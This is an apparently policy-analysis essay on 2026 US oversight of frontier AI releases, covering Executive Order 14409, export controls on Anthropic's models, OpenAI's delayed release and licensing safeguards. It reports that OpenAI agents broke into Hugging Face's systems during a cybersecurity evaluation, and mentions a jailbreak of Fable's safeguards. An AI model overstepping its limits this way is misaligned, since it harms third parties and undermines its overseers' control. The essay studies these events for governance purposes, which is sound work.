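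Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, invites companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Security Agency and other agencies would design a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes this passage to criticize the administration.

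| | 2023 Senate outline | 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill | SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Advanced general-purpose models; high-risk uses | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations; extra duties for large companies | Classified test of hacking ability |
| Stage | Development and release | Release | Release, with some reports on internal use | Before trusted partners get access |
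| Reviewer | New independent body | Department of Energy | None | NSA and other agencies |
| Standard | Adequate testing and risk management | Taking part; no pass mark | The company's own published plan | Unpublished |
| Time limit | Left open | None set | No waiting period | Up to 30 days |
| Appeal | Left open | None set | No decision to appeal | None announced |
| Permission needed? | Yes | Only proof of taking part | No | Officially no |

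The order has gaps even as written. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer could decline to join, the definition could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the 30 days run out while the testers are still working or arguing with the company. The Brennan Center reads it as letting the company go ahead, but adds that a company might fear the consequences.

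### The order against Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newest Mythos model with safeguards against misuse. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut the models down for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

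Rozenshtein finds the likely legal basis plausible. Export rules cover technology as well as goods, and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The department can also impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without inviting public comment, as it has done with chip sales to China. But Fable's users sent questions to Anthropic's computers and never received its weights, and export law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover such use, which suggests that many members doubted the law already did.

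According to *Existing Authorities*, the export rules generally exempt software that its owner has published for anyone to download. Officials can therefore act more easily against a company that keeps its model weights private than against one that publishes them, even though a company cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

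Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. Anthropic released successors to both of its models in November.

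### OpenAI's delay and the unpublished framework

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready. It had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach a general release as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved the general release.

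The delay was 12 days, compared with the nine months that a typical clinic in Lee Green's study waited for an ethics board, and OpenAI agreed to it. But nobody had announced what requirements the model had to meet, and no published rule gave officials the authority to clear it.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October it had still not been released, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Stan (2026), in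 *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the secrecy also put open-source developers at a disadvantage, because large companies had read the rules while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

The White House then added a second set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September. It centers on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitment legally binding.

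In December the companies agreed to a set of deadlines, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to check compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

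WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients after the Democrats' large gains in November, predicts more congressional oversight. It also warns companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell regulators. Such a commitment can acquire legal force, because a company that breaks it may have misled its customers or investors.

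### Whether the practice amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He thinks OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. He also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics, or give one party early access before an election.

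People with quite different politics share parts of this complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, objects that the government imposed export controls on one company's models while similar models faced only a voluntary review. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the September accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

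The censorship charge is strongest for the letter to Anthropic. If the department used the kind of letter that Rozenshtein describes, it imposed a literal license requirement, and breaking export law can bring heavy fines and prison. GPT-5.6 is a harder case, because no known rule would have made its release unlawful.

The Supreme Court has looked past that kind of formality before. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done in response. The commission had no power to ban anything, but one distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

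OpenAI could compare itself to the distributor, since the government's request came two weeks after it had shut down a competitor's best models. The comparison is incomplete because nobody has produced a threat addressed to OpenAI, and the government's stated concern was hacking. The commission was also plainly restricting speech, while courts have not decided whether a model's weights or outputs are speech. A company might also cooperate because it would prefer to find a serious flaw before release.

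Anthropic has more evidence of a bad motive. In February, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label and concluded that the government had probably acted unconstitutionally. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter. This doesn't prove that the Commerce Department was retaliating, and allies of the administration deny that it was. A published standard applied to every similar model would have made the suspicion much easier to dispel.

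### The case for looking early

The critics mostly accept that the government sometimes needs to act before a release. Conner thinks the order against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, provided the law protected companies from favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

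Early access is most useful against dangers that defenders can reduce. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and banks, a month's notice lets engineers repair some of them before criminals get the same help, whereas a lawsuit would come only afterward. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* adds that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release. If outsiders could easily remove the safeguards, the government had reason to worry about the safeguarded version too.

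That is a good argument for review, but it does not settle whether the government should be able to block a release. Hawley told Roll Call, in *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, that he would make the reporting and monitoring compulsory, and two AI safety groups also called for Congress to do so. Under a compulsory review without a veto, the government would learn what a model can do and could warn the people at risk, but a company would not need official approval to release it. The weakness is that if the testers found something terrible and the company disagreed with them, it could release the model anyway.

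### Safeguards for a power to block

Legislators can design a licensing system for AI model weights before courts decide whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled but argues that any such system should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because a law with good procedures might survive either ruling. The same procedures would also address a problem unrelated to speech, by restraining officials who want to help a friend's company.

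Government practice in 2026 falls well short of the standards in *Freedman* and *Thomas*. Chicago could refuse a park permit only on grounds listed in a public ordinance, whereas the grounds for holding back GPT-5.6 are unknown and the test under the executive order is classified. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a company could train a model to do well on questions it had seen, and the questions might reveal weaknesses in government systems. But the government could keep the questions secret and still announce which abilities it tests for, how dangerous a result has to be to hold back a model, and who makes the decision.

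The order looks better on speed. Thirty days is close to the 28 Chicago allowed itself, and if the time runs out, a company is formally free to proceed. An export letter removes that protection because it can arrive at any time and take effect immediately. The company has to stop first and contest the letter afterward, which reverses the burden that *Freedman* places on the censor.

Companies also have limited access to the courts. The 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still challenge an export order as unconstitutional, but it cannot ask a judge to strike the order down under that statute merely because the evidence was weak. Conner would require public disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model, whatever authority it uses, and would consider letting Congress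 overrule the decision.

Congress could let officials block a release for 14 days on their own authority, then require them to persuade a federal judge to extend the block. The judge could examine secret evidence in private, as judges already do in surveillance cases. Such a law would have let officials act on a sudden discovery like the Fable jailbreak, while forcing the government to explain why it took no action against similar models. It would work less well if the judge deferred to officials on national security, as judges often do.

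*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a later version of Mark and Scher's paper, concludes that due process requires the government to specify when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A court may find that a company has little to lose if it has only applied to train a model. A company with a license and paying customers has much more to lose, so the government should ordinarily give it notice and a hearing before revoking the license.

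### Compute, capability and company size

A compute threshold appeals to lawyers because a company can know before training whether it will exceed it, and an official can check by counting chips and hours. It avoids the vagueness of "risk" in the Common Rule, but it may not identify the dangerous models. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

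This is a problem for the 2025 bill, which would not require any evaluation of such models, however capable they were. It is also a problem for the parts of SB 53 that apply to each new frontier model. Outsiders can only estimate how much computing a company used, so a regulator who relies on this trigger also needs the company's records.

A lower threshold would help for a while. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and it imposes extra duties on the developer. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a company that needs 10²⁶ operations to train a dangerous model today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the European threshold. If the regulator kept lowering the threshold to follow, it would cover more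 and more harmless models built with old methods.

The executive order avoids this by testing what a model can do. That is closer to what Hamburger says the government may license, since the test identifies a danger regardless of the developer's purpose. However, the test can only be run once the model exists. A biosafety committee can look up the risk group of tuberculosis before an experiment begins, but there is no comparable list for models that haven't been trained yet. A test of hacking ability will also miss a model whose danger lies in biology or in escaping its operators' control.

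Another possibility is to regulate the company rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting that the rules apply to developers based on a measure such as their spending on AI research. This would cover a company's conduct before release and all its models, both efficient and expensive. It would exclude most university researchers, but it would also miss a small firm that made an unexpected discovery. A workable law could use company spending to decide who must report, and limit any power to block models to those that show a dangerous ability when tested.

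### A break-in during testing

Most of these schemes focus on release, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

A license for release could not have prevented this, because no release was involved. The agents were inside an evaluation of the kind a licensing agency would want to see before deciding. A rule that required more testing could even have made such an accident more likely if the tests were poorly contained.

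A training license would have come early enough but might not have helped either. The reviewer would have had to use a plan and the behavior of earlier models to predict what the agents would do in a particular test months later. Biosafety rules are a better comparison because they govern containment during the experiment. An AI regulator could set standards for isolating a capable model during tests and internal work, inspect without warning, and require permission only for the riskiest evaluations. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that it is possible to set constraints on development as well as deployment that outsiders can verify and audit.

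Disclosure rules in SB 53 already cover risks from internal use, at least for the largest developers. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such disclosures would be useful because a model that helps design its successor may have great influence long before any customer sees it.

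California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to isolate their agents, even though they won't need anyone's permission to run tests. A company like OpenAI could pay for the damage in this case, but not for the disasters that proponents of licensing fear most.

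### Old failings in new designs

If release required a full license, reviewers would face the pressure toward excess caution that Hyman describes. The bias would probably be weaker than on an ethics board, because an AI company, unlike a sociologist whose study never goes ahead, has lobbyists and can complain to the president. The Brennan Center notes that some developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while seeking exemptions. The agency might therefore be too strict with newcomers and too lenient with companies that have allies in the White House.

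Its staff could also be overworked, like the Johns Hopkins board that approved Ellen Roche's study. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the tests under the 2026 order, has lost about a third of its employees. The NSA has more expertise, but it may want to use the same models it judges for being too good at hacking. The Center for AI Safety cites a *Financial Times* report that the NSA was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. In June, officials reportedly told the government's civilian AI testing center to stop publishing its evaluations, which leaves outsiders with less evidence to check the reviewers' work.

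Licensing AI training would raise the same problem as Jesse Gelsinger's case, in which the board approved a protocol that the researchers later broke. A regulator would have to monitor the work after approving it. The Common Rule does this by requiring approval for nearly every change. An AI agency that copied this requirement would soon be ruling on minor updates, as ethics boards have ruled on fonts. The agency could instead require a new application only when a change gave the model a dangerous ability or weakened its containment.

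The 2025 bill would at least send every developer to the same reviewer, so a company would not face 43 boards with different opinions. But a model could fail the evaluation and still go on sale, so the reviewers might end up like the ethics committee in Zurich, which saw the problem but could only give advice. The voluntary framework has the same weakness, and it also leaves out any company that declines to take part, much as the NIH Guidelines left out the laboratory in Reedley. The export letter filled the gap in Anthropic's case, but it came after the work was finished, as the bird flu board's advice did.

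SB 53 gives officials no power to censor a model, though California's dispute with xAI shows that even disclosure requirements can raise First Amendment questions. The law's weakness is that it depends on companies to notice and report their own accidents. Such reporting can fail, as it did when Texas A&M went more than a year without reporting an infected worker. Outside auditors could help, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require independent audits of frontier developers. But under the December commitments each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor the same incentive to be lenient as a commercial ethics board that depends on fees from drug companies. Congress could remove much of that incentive by having a public agency assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that all the companies contribute to.
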